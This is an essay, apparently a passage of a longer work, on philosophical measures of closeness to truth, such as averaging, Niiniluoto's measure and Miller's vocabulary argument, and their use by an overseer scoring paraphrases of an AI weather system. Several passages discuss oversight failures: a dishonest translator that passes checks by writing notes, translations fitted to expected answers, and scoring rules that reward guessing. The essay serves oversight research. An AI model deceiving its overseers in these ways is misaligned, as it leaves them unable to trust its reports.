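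The size of the vocabulary also matters. Suppose the harbour had twenty pairs of words. One forecast uses ten words, all correct, and leaves out the other ten. Another uses all twenty and gets one wrong. The average score puts the second forecast five times closer to the truth than the first. Niiniluoto's formula with equal weights puts the first about a hundred times closer than the second. Ten correct words rule out all but about a thousand of the million possible states, so the formula adds almost no penalty for the ten missing words.

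Kuipers proposes three further measures, which favour precision most. Each takes a statement's closeness to the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1, and divides it by the number of states the statement allows. They differ in whether closeness depends on the nearest of those states, their average or a mixture. On all three, "hot, rainy and still" gets 2/3 and the true "hot and rainy" gets at most 1/2, so an overseer who used them would rather have a forecaster guess wrongly about the wind than leave it out. Even "cold, dry and windy", with two mistakes, gets 1/3, more than "hot", which gets at most 1/4.

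### Is a stronger truth always closer?

Much of the disagreement comes from Popper's principle that the stronger of two true statements is always closer to the truth. Niiniluoto's measure satisfies this principle because two true statements both have a nearest distance of zero, and the weaker one allows extra states, which increase the sum.

The average score violates it, as its equivalent in the previous section did. The forecast "It will be cold and dry, or hot, rainy and windy" is true and rules out five of the eight states, but its average distance from the truth is 1.67. "Hot or cold", which rules out nothing, has a better score of 1.5. A defender of averaging can reply that two of the three remaining states are cold and dry, so the forecast misleads people. A follower of Popper can answer that every state the forecast rules out is wrong, so anyone who later learns that the day will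 be hot can infer that it will also be rainy and windy.

One argument against Popper's principle, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also uses the number of planets, which is eight. The false answers "10 to 20", "11 to 20" and so on up to "20" become more specific and further from the truth. Adding "or 8" to each answer makes them all true, while adding "or 9" leaves them all false. According to the argument, it would be strange if the "or 8" answers steadily improved while the "or 9" answers steadily got worse. If the "or 8" answers get worse too, then a stronger truth can be further from the truth.

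This supports averaging less than it seems to. The average distance is 6.4 for "8, or 10 to 20". It rises to 8.4 for "8, or 17 to 20", as the argument requires, but then drops to 6 for "8 or 20", so the last answer scores better than the first. That isn't obviously wrong, since "8 or 20" leaves only two candidates and one of them is correct, but the argument relies on the answers getting steadily worse.

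A related dispute concerns hedged mistakes. Suppose a forecaster wrongly says "cold", then weakens this to "cold or still", which is also false. The average distance falls from 2 to 1.83, so the hedge counts as an improvement. Cevolani and Festa defend this result because the weaker statement gives less false information. They report that Niiniluoto sees no improvement, because the nearest state that the forecast allows still contains one mistake and the forecast now rules out less.

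People also disagree about how to settle such questions. Tichý trusted judgements about particular cases and rejected principles that conflicted with them. Popper and Miller trusted general principles and distrusted untrained intuition. Niiniluoto has argued for adjusting judgements and principles to each other until they agree.

### Oddie's argument for averaging

Schurz and Weingartner regard this lack of agreement as the main defect of the likeness approach. They argue that even if everyone accepts the distances between states, there are many ways to turn them into a score for statements and no objective way to choose. Their own numerical score also needs a choice of weights, so it does not fully avoid the problem.

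Oddie answered in 2013 with three principles that a likeness theorist should find attractive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The compatibility of the approaches* sets them out:

- *Uniform distance*: if all the states that a statement allows are at the same distance from the actual state, the statement is at that distance too.
- *Pareto*: replacing an allowed state with one at least as close to the actual state never takes the statement further from the truth.
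- *Difference*: the effect of such a replacement depends at most on the distances of the old and new states and on how many states the statement allows.

Averaging is the only way of scoring that satisfies all three principles. If a statement allows n states, all at distance a, then by the first principle the statement is also at distance a. Replacing its states one by one with states at distance b eventually puts the statement at distance b, a total change of b − a. By the third principle, each of the n replacements has the same effect, so each changes the statement's distance by (b − a)/n. Replacements like these can produce any other statement with n states, and adding up their effects gives the average of its states' distances. This sketch assumes that there are enough states at each distance to make the replacements. If some states count for more than others, a similar argument leads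 to a weighted average.

The nearest–furthest score violates the difference principle. If a forecast allows only the three states with two mistakes, replacing one of them with a state that has one mistake improves the score from 2 to 1.5. Replacing a second one in the same way leaves the score at 1.5, because the nearest and furthest distances stay the same. Under averaging, each replacement improves the score by 1/3 of a point.

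Niiniluoto's measure violates uniform distance. The statement "exactly one of the words 'hot', 'rainy' and 'windy' is wrong" allows three states, all at distance 1, and its simple min-sum score is 2. "Hot, rainy and still" allows only one of those states and scores 1. Niiniluoto would not count this as a fault, because one of the thirteen conditions he proposed for a good measure, "thin better than fat", requires a statement that allows two equally distant false states to score worse than a statement that allows only one of them. According to Kuipers, Niiniluoto's measure does best on these thirteen conditions, although it meets some only with suitable weights. The average fails "thin better than fat" as well as Popper's principle. Each measure therefore does best by its defender's standards, and Oddie's proof will persuade only people who already accept uniform distance and the difference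 principle.

Oddie's principles also show a drawback of combining averaging with Popper's principle. Under averaging, adding a state to a true statement takes it further from the truth only if the new state is further away than the average of the states already there. Popper's principle requires the addition always to take the statement further from the truth, even when the statement already allows everything except the nearest false state. The nearest false state must therefore be further away than the average of all the others. Every false statement is then further from the truth than "hot or cold", and so than any true statement. The harbour's distances do not meet this requirement, since the nearest false states are at distance 1 and the other seven states average about 1.6.

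The approaches can still be combined if all seven false states count as equally wrong, each at distance 1. Then "hot and rainy" averages 1/2, "hot" 3/4 and "hot or cold" 7/8, so stronger truths are closer, as Popper wanted. But every false statement scores exactly 1, so "hot, rainy and still" is no better than "cold, dry and still". Popper's definition failed because of the same defect. Oddie concludes that the approaches are compatible, "but only just", and that combining them requires giving up too much. He also concedes that keeping only demands about content, without his strong likeness principles, would leave truthlikeness underdetermined.

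In 2007, Zwart and Maarten Franssen had argued more pessimistically that any apparent compromise between content and likeness favors one of them. They adapted a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, who showed that no method of combining voters' rankings can meet a few reasonable conditions at once. Oddie objects that they defined both approaches too narrowly. Their definitions exclude Popper's original proposal from the content approach and Tichý's averaging from the likeness approach.

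### Choosing a measure for oversight

Mărginean argues that no single formula can fit all our intuitions about closeness to the truth, and proposes adjusting the weights once the truth is known. That may work for scoring past forecasts, but an overseer who has to approve a paraphrase before the truth is known needs a measure that is already fixed. Otherwise, anyone who prefers a particular paraphrase can look for weights that give it a better score.

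For plain lists of claims, the average score has the most in its favour. It is easy to calculate, even with a vocabulary of twenty words and a million states, because the overseer only has to count wrong and missing words. It also has a clear meaning, as it is the number of mistakes a listener can expect to make by picking one of the allowed states at random. The score violates Popper's principle, but this does no harm here because adding a true word to a list of true words always improves the score.

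The average encourages guessing because it penalizes a wrong word only twice as much as a missing one. A forecaster who is 60 per cent sure that the day will be still faces an expected penalty of 0.4 for saying so and a penalty of 0.5 for leaving the wind out. Training an AI system to do well on this score would encourage it to guess too. An overseer can discourage guessing by penalizing errors more heavily. If a false claim counts double in Cevolani and Festa's simple count, mentioning the wind improves the expected score only when the forecaster is more than two-thirds sure.

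Niiniluoto's measure suits an overseer who has to judge statements containing "or" and "if" and wants a guarantee that a system can never improve its score by withholding part of the truth. The weights let the overseer decide how much falsehood matters compared with vagueness. But the same weights can have very different effects in a larger vocabulary, as the twenty-word example shows, so the overseer should first test them on forecasts whose ranking is obvious.

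Hilpinen's comparison needs no weights and never ranks a false paraphrase above a true one, which is a sensible precaution if a false word could be dangerous. The furthest allowed state also shows how wrong people could be about the weather while believing only the paraphrase. However, the comparison gives the overseer no answer in cases like "hot" against "hot, rainy and still".

Whichever measure the overseer uses, it helps to record wrong words and missing words separately. "Hot" and "hot, rainy and still" both have an average distance of 1 from the facts, but only a sailor who hears "hot" knows to ask about the wind.

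## Choosing the vocabulary in which closeness is measured

Every score so far counts errors using the harbour's vocabulary, so it depends on that vocabulary. In 1974 David Miller showed that changing the vocabulary can reverse a ranking of claims by closeness to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the most powerful and influential argument against the likeness approach.

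### Miller's argument

Miller keeps the word "hot" and defines two new ones. A day is *Minnesotan* if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and *Arizonan* if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. Anyone who knows which of these three words apply to a day can work out whether it is rainy and whether it is windy, so the new vocabulary describes the same eight states as the old one.

Tomorrow will be hot, rainy and windy. Weather is "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still, so tomorrow will also be hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. The forecast "cold, rainy and windy" contains one mistake in the original vocabulary, but in the new one it becomes "cold, not Minnesotan and not Arizonan", which is wrong on all three counts. "Cold, dry and still" contains three mistakes in the original vocabulary but only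 one in the new one, where it becomes "cold, Minnesotan and Arizonan".

| Forecast in the harbour's words | Mistakes | The same forecast in the new words | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy, windy | 0 | Hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 0 |
| Hot, rainy, still | 1 | Hot, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 1 |
| Hot, dry, windy | 1 | Hot, not Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |
| Hot, dry, still | 2 | Hot, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
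| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Cold, rainy, still | 2 | Cold, not Minnesotan, Arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | Cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

Only two rows change, but this also changes the scores of vaguer forecasts. "Rainy and windy" is true and allows two states, the actual one and "cold, rainy, windy". Its average distance from the truth rises from 0.5 to 1.5, the same as that of "hot or cold". In the new vocabulary, a forecaster who correctly warns the sailor of wind and rain gets no more credit than one who says nothing. Counting true consequences gives the same result, because "rainy and windy" does not imply "hot", "Minnesotan" or "Arizonan".

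Other definitions can change the measured closeness even more. A vocabulary of three terms gives each of the eight states its own combination of three yes-or-no answers, and there are thousands of ways to do that. For any two false forecasts that each describe a complete state, there is a vocabulary in which the first forecast has one mistake and the second has three, and another in which those counts are reversed.

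There is no logical reason to treat either vocabulary as basic, because each defines the other in exactly the same way. Someone who grew up with the new vocabulary could treat "Minnesotan" as the simple idea and "rainy" as the compound one, defining a rainy day as one that is hot if and only if it is Minnesotan, and a windy day as one that is hot if and only if it is Arizonan.

Using numbers instead of words doesn't avoid the problem. Fitelson (2011), in *Accuracy, Language Dependence and Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, gives an example that Popper published in 1972, using a method of Miller's. We can treat its two quantities as the speeds of two boats, in some common unit.

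| | First boat | Second boat | Second minus twice the first | Twice the second minus three times the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Forecast A | 0.150 | 1.225 | 0.925 | 2.000 |
| Forecast B | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 1.700 |

Forecast B is closer to the truth about both speeds, but forecast A is closer on both combined quantities. The definitions are again symmetrical, because applying the same two formulas to the combined quantities gives back the speeds.

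Fitelson extends the argument to probabilities. Suppose someone gives rain a probability of 1/2 and no rain a probability of 1/4, which is a mistake because the two should sum to one. If accuracy depends on the squared errors, changing them to 5/8 and 3/8 improves accuracy whether or not it rains. Fitelson then defines two new quantities in terms of the old ones, and when accuracy is measured on these, the original numbers are more accurate than the corrected ones whether or not it rains. It is less clear that this reversal matters, because it does so only if someone who accepts the first pair of estimates must also accept their translations into the new quantities. Fitelson notes that they need not if an estimate is an average over the possible values.

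### Why the problem is worse with an AI system

The philosopher Miller invented his words, and the real cases in the history of science are milder. Physicists, for instance, can formulate classical mechanics with mass and position as the basic quantities, or with mass and momentum. But an AI system may have different basic terms from the people who oversee it. GraphCast, for example, had no single internal component for a cyclone's intensity.

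Suppose the harbour's system represents the weather internally as "hot", "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan", perhaps because this helps track whether heat and rain arrive together. The overseer asks it which of two false paraphrases is closer to its claim. If the system measures distance in its own terms, it will rank "cold, dry and still" as closer than "cold, rainy and windy", and the sailor, given that paraphrase, will expect a still day.

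The overseer could also misjudge which mistakes the system is likely to make. If the system is wrong only about the temperature, its claim changes from "hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan" to "cold, Minnesotan and Arizonan". To the people at the harbour, the forecast then looks wrong about everything. So distance in the system's terms may be a better guide to which mistakes to expect, even though distance in human terms better indicates how much a mistake will harm the sailor.

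Experiments can partly show how different the two vocabularies are. *Asking without Telling* (2020) looked for the categories that two early language models, ELMo and BERT, had formed on their own. Some matched human categories, such as people in ELMo and dates in BERT, but both models also separated small numbers from large ones. The categories such a method finds can depend on its design as well as on the model, so an overseer may find several candidates for "the system's own vocabulary".

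Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, reach the more optimistic conclusion that different minds largely converge on the same concepts by default. They point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they did not already divide up the world much as adults do. Neural networks also contain a lot of structure that people can interpret, and engineers have merged parts of different networks. Such convergence makes a wholesale mismatch less likely, but Miller's reversal requires only a few differences in what counts as basic.

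### Terms that mark real divisions in nature

Many philosophers answer Miller by saying that only some terms mark real divisions in nature. "Minnesotan" doesn't, because it groups hot, wet days with cold, dry ones that have little in common with them. According to the philosopher David Armstrong, we have to learn from developed science which terms mark real divisions, and the best guess so far is the basic terms of our best physics.

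However, this answer may not support using the harbour's vocabulary. "Hot", "rainy" and "windy" are not basic terms of physics either. If a system predicts the atmosphere much better than people do, its terms may match the real divisions better than human terms do. On this view, a paraphrase that is nearly right in human terms could still be far from the truth.

The overseer also has to find out which terms are the real ones. Suppose she knows only that tomorrow will be rainy, and has to compare the forecasts "cold, rainy and windy" and "cold, dry and windy". In the harbour's vocabulary, the first must be closer to the truth, because the two differ only about rain. In Miller's vocabulary, the second is closer if the day turns out hot, rainy and windy.

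The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests a way to proceed if there is evidence about which terms are real, such as whether they enter into genuine causal relations. The overseer can assign each candidate vocabulary a probability and average the distances. If she gives the harbour's vocabulary 80 per cent and Miller's 20 per cent, "cold, rainy and windy" has 1.4 expected mistakes and "cold, dry and still" has 2.6. The ranking reverses only if she thinks Miller's vocabulary is more likely. This method is practical if she has a short list of candidates and some evidence to choose between them.

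Wentworth and Lorell's mathematics offers one kind of evidence. They consider two agents who make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables. They ask when the first agent can be sure that its variable is a function of the second agent's, whatever the second agent's variable is. The answer is that the first agent's variable must meet two conditions:

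- Once its value is known, the observations are independent of each other.
- Each observation is enough by itself to determine its value.

One example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. You can work out the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once you know it, the details of one chunk give you no further information about a distant one. The result also holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

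One part of the proof is useful to an overseer by itself. If each of two observations determines some fact, then any variable that accounts for everything they have in common must also determine that fact. Suppose people can tell whether it is windy from the flags alone or from the waves alone. If the system's internal variables fully explain the connection between flags and waves, those variables must also determine whether it is windy, however strange they are.

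But this does not answer Miller's argument. If each observation reveals both whether the day is hot and whether it is rainy, it also reveals whether the day is Minnesotan, so both vocabularies pass the test. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but Miller's two vocabularies already translate into each other perfectly. An overseer can use the conditions to find terms that the system is likely to share, but she needs another reason to count errors in those terms.

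The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors offers such a reason by proposing that natural properties cover *convex* regions of a space of qualities, which means that anything between two things with the property also has it. On a chart of temperature against rainfall, hot days fill one side and rainy days another. Minnesotan days fill two opposite corners, and a straight line between the corners will usually pass through days that are not Minnesotan. Gärdenfors supports the proposal with linguistic and other empirical evidence. But someone has to choose the axes of the chart, and evidence from human languages cannot show which axes an AI system uses.

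### Do the two vocabularies say the same thing?

Pavel Tichý, whose measure Miller was attacking, denied that the two vocabularies translate into each other, and Graham Oddie also defended this reply. If "hot, rainy and windy" and "hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan" are different claims, they can lie at different distances from other claims without contradiction.

The argument relies on which states are adjacent, meaning that they differ on exactly one basic term. "Hot, rainy and windy" is adjacent to "cold, rainy and windy". Their supposed translations, "hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan" and "cold, not Minnesotan and not Arizonan", differ on all three terms, so they are not adjacent. If both translations were exact, the same two states would be both adjacent and not adjacent, so at least one translation must fail.

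This proof assumes that a state's neighbours are part of what makes it the state it is. A critic can object that on a cold, rainy and windy day the same rain falls and the same air moves, whatever anyone calls it. Raclavský answers in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude* that possible states are ways of conceiving of the weather rather than pieces of weather, so they depend on a set of concepts.

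Kit Fine reaches a similar conclusion using *truthmaker semantics*, in which, roughly, the meaning of a sentence depends on the particular facts that would make it true. This approach distinguishes meanings more finely than classical logic does, and it does not define truth in terms of whole possible worlds (Champollion 2024, *Truthmaker Semantics and Natural Language Semantics*). For example, rain alone makes "rainy" true. "Hot if and only if Minnesotan" is true on exactly the same days, but it also takes facts about heat to make it true, so it means something different.

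Raclavský compares Miller's demand for a fixed score to insisting that a distance be the same number in metres and in yards. Anyone comparing two theories should first express both in the same basic concepts, just as they would convert two measurements to the same unit. This is good advice, but the analogy is misleading because changing from the harbour's words to Miller's changes which of two guesses is closer, while changing from metres to yards never does. Raclavský accepts that no set of concepts is privileged and that scores have to vary with the set. Miller and another critic, Miloš Taliga, published replies in 2008, and Raclavský rejected both in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude Vindicated*.

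The reply has an awkward consequence. Suppose two groups of forecasters have the same evidence about the weather, but one uses the harbour's words and the other uses Miller's. The first group predicts "cold, rainy and windy" and the second predicts "cold, not Minnesotan and not Arizonan". Both expect the same weather, yet the first group is close to the truth and the second is as far from it as possible. If the choice of concepts is only a matter of taste, it is hard to see what either group has achieved.

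The reply does at least justify a rule that overseers should always name the vocabulary when they report a closeness score and never compare scores from different vocabularies. But the advice to convert both claims to one vocabulary is hard to follow when the source claim has no human wording. Often the only option is to convert the paraphrase, by finding which of the system's internal states fit it.

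### Fixing the question first

Another reply is that closeness only makes sense relative to a question someone wants answered. The sailor wants to know whether it will be windy, so "cold, rainy and windy" gives the right answer and "cold, dry and still" gives the wrong one. Redefining the words cannot change this, because a forecast that is right about the wind is still right about it after translation. When the question has only two possible answers, a forecast that answers it is either right or wrong, so there are no degrees of closeness for Miller's argument to reverse.

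The problem returns when the question has several parts. "What will the weather be like?" can be divided into heat, rain and wind, or into heat and Miller's two conditions. The people who ask can often settle which division to use by saying what they will do with the answer. The sailor has one plan for windy days and another for still ones, but no plan that depends on whether the day is Minnesotan. So there is good reason to treat "windy" as basic when scoring forecasts for sailors, even if it marks no deep division in nature.

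This reply is the easiest for an overseer to apply. She writes down the question and its parts before she sees any paraphrase. The scores then apply only to that question, so a farmer who needs to know about rain will need another set. People may also leave out something important because they have no word for it. If a sailor asks only about the wind, a paraphrase can score well without mentioning a long swell from a distant storm, even when the swell is the real danger.

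### What survives a change of vocabulary

An overseer who cannot choose one vocabulary can score the paraphrases in several and see which rankings hold in all of them. In both vocabularies above, "hot, rainy and still" ranks above "hot, dry and still" because it contains one mistake rather than two, and "hot and rainy" ranks above "hot". The overseer can rely on these rankings more than on the ranking of "cold, rainy and windy" above "cold, dry and still", which depends entirely on the vocabulary.

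She cannot ask for agreement across every possible vocabulary, because for any two complete but false forecasts, some vocabulary reverses their ranking. The check therefore depends on which vocabularies she lists, and each should have a use apart from the check. The list might include the words sailors use, the quantities meteorologists measure, and sets of components found by separate analyses of the AI system. She should also fix the list before calculating any scores, or someone who dislikes a result can add a vocabulary that overturns it.

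Some comparisons hold in any vocabulary, because translation doesn't change which statements are true or which imply which. Niiniluoto's measure ranks the stronger of two true statements closer to the truth whatever the basic terms are. The average score doesn't always do so. In Miller's vocabulary, it gives "rainy and windy" the same score as "hot or cold", although "rainy and windy" is stronger. This is a reason to prefer Niiniluoto's measure when the vocabulary is in doubt and the paraphrases are true.

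*Do You Know What I Mean?* (Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin, 2025) bases its account of inexact translation on implication rather than on counting errors. In its example, one person describes oil prices in steps of 10 dollars and another in steps of 100 yuan (15 dollars). The second person's statement "between 500 and 700 yuan" means between 75 and 105 dollars, which the first person cannot express exactly. The *outer translation* is the most specific statement in the first person's language that must be true if the original is, which is "between 70 and 110 dollars". The *inner translation* is the most general statement in that language that guarantees the original, which is "between 80 and 100 dollars".

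If the system's claim is that there will be heavy rain, great heat and a 30-knot wind from the northeast, its outer translation is "hot, rainy and windy". An overseer who passes on only outer translations will never turn a true claim into a false paraphrase. The claim has no useful inner translation, because no consistent statement in the harbour's vocabulary guarantees a wind of exactly 30 knots. The gap between the two translations shows how much the paraphrase loses, and Guerdjikova and colleagues turn it into a range of probabilities for the original claim.

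The method doesn't rank false paraphrases, so it can't help people choose between them. Also, sometimes there is no outer translation. For example, oil prices briefly fell below zero early in the Covid pandemic, and a language in which negative prices are impossible has no statement general enough to cover that case. Guerdjikova and colleagues prove that translations of this kind exist exactly when both languages can be read as partial descriptions of one shared set of possibilities. For a system that has noticed possibilities people have never considered, the shared set may have to include states that no human sentence covers.

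### Translations fitted to the expected answers

Engineers don't start with a translation from a neural network's internal states into human words. They have to find one, and if they put too few limits on the search, they can make almost any answers come out true.

Suppose again that the wind gauge has jammed at "no wind", and that engineers train a translator to match the answers of people who read it. The translator can do so by using "still" for whatever internal pattern occurs when the gauge reads zero. This changes the meaning of "still" from "there is no wind" to "the gauge reads zero". Under the new meaning, the word correctly describes the system's state, and the translator may not even have predicted what a person would think.

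In the standard logic of "all" and "some", every consistent set of sentences has some interpretation that makes all of them true. A large network contains a great many patterns that words could be matched to, so finding a dictionary of such matches that makes the expected answers true is very weak evidence that the dictionary is right.

One common way to explain a neural network is to propose a simple algorithm and look for a map from the network's internal states to the algorithm's steps. Researchers then transplant internal states from one input to another and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025)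 draws the same conclusion about unrestricted maps.

In one experiment, the task was to work out who receives something in a sentence about two people. Sutter and colleagues found maps that matched an algorithm for this task with 100 per cent accuracy in untrained language models with random settings. They also found maps for small trained models that could not do the task.

Restricting the search to simple, linear maps removes the problem, but it may miss information the network stores in a more complicated way. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity, but they found that the map needed for a perfect match became simpler as a model was trained. An overseer can therefore check how simple a translation is, and whether an equally simple one would be as accurate on an untrained copy of the network. If it would, the translation is no evidence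 of what the system has learned.

An older proposal judges a translation by whether it preserves predictions, rather than by whether it gives the answers people expect. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers an agent that replaces one model of the world with another and has to carry its goals across. The paper looks for a map between the models that lets each simulate the other. To test a map, one translates a state from the new model into the old, uses the old model to predict the effect of an action, translates the result back, and compares it with the new model's prediction. A dictionary that attached "still" to the jammed gauge would do badly, because people's rules for what boats do on still days would give the wrong predictions. The test can therefore expose a bad translation, but it can't choose the basic terms, because Miller's two vocabularies would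 both pass.

Abram Demski, in *ELK Thought Dump*, argues that eliciting latent knowledge is fundamentally a problem about meaning. A system trained only to predict its own observations has what Demski calls a first-person perspective, like someone who can say "left" and "right" but not "west" and "east". To communicate, two agents need a third-person language that both can translate into. Demski then considers several accounts of what would make a translation correct.

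One possible requirement is that the system's internal states should have the same pattern of cause and effect as the things they represent. In a computer model of a hurricane, changing the air pressure at one place should affect the rest of the model as it would affect the real storm. But this fails when a system reasons backwards, for example from today's damage to yesterday's wind, because the calculation then runs from effect to cause.

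Demski next suggests having the translator alter the system's internal state so that the system "believes" a different answer, then checking whether the other answers change sensibly. A dishonest translator could pass this test by writing notes in one part of the system and using them to work out what a person would say. Demski points out that this would look suspicious, because the translator would read the same part whatever the question.

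According to *inferentialism*, the meaning of a term depends only on how people use it. Someone who writes "@" wherever others write "2", and follows all the same rules, means two by it. These rules must cover more than logic. In Miller's example, "rainy" and "Minnesotan" play exactly symmetrical logical roles, but they differ in use because people say "rainy" when they see water falling. Demski counts reasoning from observations, and reasoning that leads to action, as part of a term's use.

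Demski finds the *truth-tracking* account of meaning most useful in practice. On this account, a report of wind means wind to the extent that it correlates with actual wind, so one report can track several things at once. The GraphCast component that an engineer might label "cyclone here" would partly mean "here now" and partly "here in six hours". Demski admits that this makes meaning a cloud of probabilities instead of a specific claim, which is less definite than people usually take it to be.

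The overseer can also check for truth-tracking by finding days when the gauge and the wind disagreed and someone at the harbour wrote down what the flags were doing. Demski warns that a correlation found in training may not last once the system is in use, so she should choose days that the engineers did not use to build the dictionary. If the translator outputs "still" whenever the gauge reads zero, even when the flags are standing straight out, the word describes the gauge reading rather than the wind.

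## Handling rounding, omission and idealisation

People simplify on purpose, even when they have a well-chosen vocabulary. A forecaster who expects a wind of 28.6 knots may round it to 30 and leave out a slight swell. She may also call the wind "steady", knowing that it will gust, because a steady wind makes it easier to work out how a boat will drift. This is an *idealisation*, a statement that people know to be false but use because it simplifies. Any of these simplifications can be harmless or dangerous, and a score that treats them all as ordinary mistakes will often misjudge them.

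### Rounding a number

How close a rounded figure has to be depends on why people want it. In *Truth and approximations*, Sadock (1977) imagines a man, Sam, and a cockroach who are both five feet eight. "Approximately six feet tall" is a poor estimate for Sam but a much better one for the cockroach, although the error is four inches in both cases. Sadock explains the difference by the purpose of the conversation. Four inches matter to someone who wants to recognise Sam, but not to someone who has just learned that a cockroach is the size of a man.

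An overseer can make the purpose explicit by choosing a scale for the error. Romero (2026), in *A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements*, scores a numerical claim like this, with a minimum of zero:

closeness = 1 − (size of the error ÷ scale)

If a forecast is 27 knots and the wind blows at 30, the error is 3 knots. Measured as a share of the true speed, that error gives the forecast a score of 0.9. Measured against 6 knots, which might be the margin that decides which sails to set, it gives a score of 0.5.

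Changing the scale never reverses which of two descriptions is closer when they give a single quantity, but it can when they give several. In one of Romero's examples, two electrical components have measured resistances of 100 and 200 ohms. One description gives them as 90 and 240, and another as 98 and 250. If each error is divided by the measured value, the average closeness scores are 0.85 and 0.865, so the second description is slightly closer. If both errors are divided by 200 ohms, the scores are 0.875 and 0.87, so the first is closer.

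The ranking of two forecasts can also depend on how the penalty grows with the error. Suppose one forecast is exactly right about the temperature but out by the full scale on the wind, while another is out by 0.6 of the scale on both. If the penalty equals the error, their average scores are 0.5 and 0.4. If the penalty is the square of the error, the scores are 0.5 and 0.64, so the second forecast ranks higher. Romero uses the first penalty but accepts that this is a convention.

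The philosopher Thomas Weston treated approximate truth as truth within a stated error. For example, "The wind will blow at 30 knots" is approximately true to within 2 knots if the wind blows at 28 to 32 knots. In *On Approximate Truth*, Osherson et al. give a related definition for whole descriptions, under which a sentence is approximately true of one situation if it is exactly true of another that approximates it. By this definition, a forecast of "30 knots" is exactly true of a possible day, and the overseer has to decide whether that day is close enough to the real one.

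Approximate truth is harder to reason with than truth. Osherson et al. prove that no computer program could list all the laws of logic for approximate truth in their sense, although a program can list all the laws of the standard logic of "all" and "some". Weston warns against drawing conclusions freely from approximately true theories, since a small error in a premise can become a large one in the conclusion.

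### A sentence about a pendulum

Many physics lessons include the claim that a pendulum's period, the time it takes to swing across and back, does not depend on the width of its swing. Gravity pulls the bob back with a force proportional to the sine of its angle from the vertical, but textbooks usually replace the sine with the angle itself. The force then doubles when the displacement doubles, so the bob covers a wide arc in the same time as a narrow one. This replacement overstates the force by about 2 per cent at 20 degrees and by 57 per cent at 90 degrees. Because the real force is weaker, wide swings take longer than narrow ones.

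If T₀ is the period from the simple formula and θ is the greatest angle from the vertical, in radians, the real period without friction is:

T = T₀ × (1 + θ²/16 + 11θ⁴/3072 + …)

| Greatest angle from the vertical | How much longer the real period is than T₀ |
|---|---|
| 5 degrees | 0.05% |
| 20 degrees | 0.8% |
| 45 degrees | 4% |
| 90 degrees | 18% |
| 150 degrees | 76% |

The sentence is therefore nearly true of swings up to 20 degrees, badly wrong about swings of 90 degrees, and false as a law covering every width. Under Weston's approach, allowing a larger error would not make the law true, because the period grows without limit as the swing approaches the upright position. But the approach supports the narrower, true claim that for swings of up to 20 degrees, the width changes the period by less than 1 per cent.

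Even this error is too large for some purposes. If a clockmaker used the simple formula for a pendulum that swings 20 degrees each way, the clock would lose about 11 minutes a day.

The sentence "The wind at the harbour mouth is the same as at the quay" may be right to within a knot on most days but wrong by 15 knots when the wind is from the north. Nobody can judge how close it is to the truth without knowing which days it is meant to cover.

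### Leaving something out

The simple pendulum formula also leaves out air resistance. Chakravartty argues in *Truth and Representation in Science* that omissions and idealisations need different tests. A description that only leaves out factors is exactly true of some possible system, here a pendulum in a vacuum. It is an incomplete description of a real pendulum, and Chakravartty measures its closeness to the truth by how many of the relevant factors it includes.

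An idealisation may not be true of anything that could exist. When Newton derived Kepler's laws of planetary motion, he assumed that the sun was at rest, which by his own theory would require it to have infinite mass. Chakravartty judges an idealisation by how badly it distorts the things it describes.

Counting the factors in a description is too crude a test by itself. Air resistance makes little difference to a few swings of a lead bob, but it soon stops a swinging ball of crumpled paper. Northcott (2004), in *Approximate truth and causal strength in science*, objects to earlier accounts of approximate truth partly because they cannot explain why two errors that look equally serious to a logician can differ greatly in their effects, and concludes that some form of weighting is needed. Strevens (2020) argues that forecasters and decision-makers can safely omit or simplify factors that make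 no difference to what they want to predict. A forecaster can leave out a slight swell when advising the captain of a large ferry, but perhaps not when advising someone in a rowing boat.

Sometimes people cannot leave a factor out without saying something false about it. Calculating how long a pendulum will keep swinging requires some value for air resistance, and ignoring air resistance means setting it to zero. Potochnik's *Abandoning Veritism* describes a similar case in biology, where scientists who use game theory to explain cooperation between organisms have to assume something about inheritance. They assume, falsely, that strategies spread exactly in proportion to their success. If a factor is missing from a paraphrase, the overseer should find out whether someone set it to zero in a calculation.

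### Correcting an idealisation step by step

The Polish philosopher Leszek Nowak thought that scientists often begin with a deliberately simple law and then correct it. Niiniluoto (2018), in *Explanation by Idealized Theories*, illustrates this with the ideal gas law, pV = RT. Here p is the pressure of a fixed amount of gas, V its volume, T its temperature and R a constant. The law is false of real gases because their molecules attract each other and take up space. If a stands for the attraction and b for the space, Nowak's method produces three statements:

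1. If a = 0 and b = 0, then pV = RT.
2. If b = 0, then pV = RT − a/V.
3. (p + a/V²)(V − b) = RT.

The last is van der Waals' law, which may itself need correcting for other factors. For carbon dioxide at 27°C and ordinary atmospheric pressure, the ideal law gives a pressure only about 0.4 per cent higher than van der Waals' law. Compressing the gas to a twenty-fifth of its volume increases the difference to about 11 per cent. So the ideal law, like the sentence about the pendulum, is close to the truth only within a limited range.

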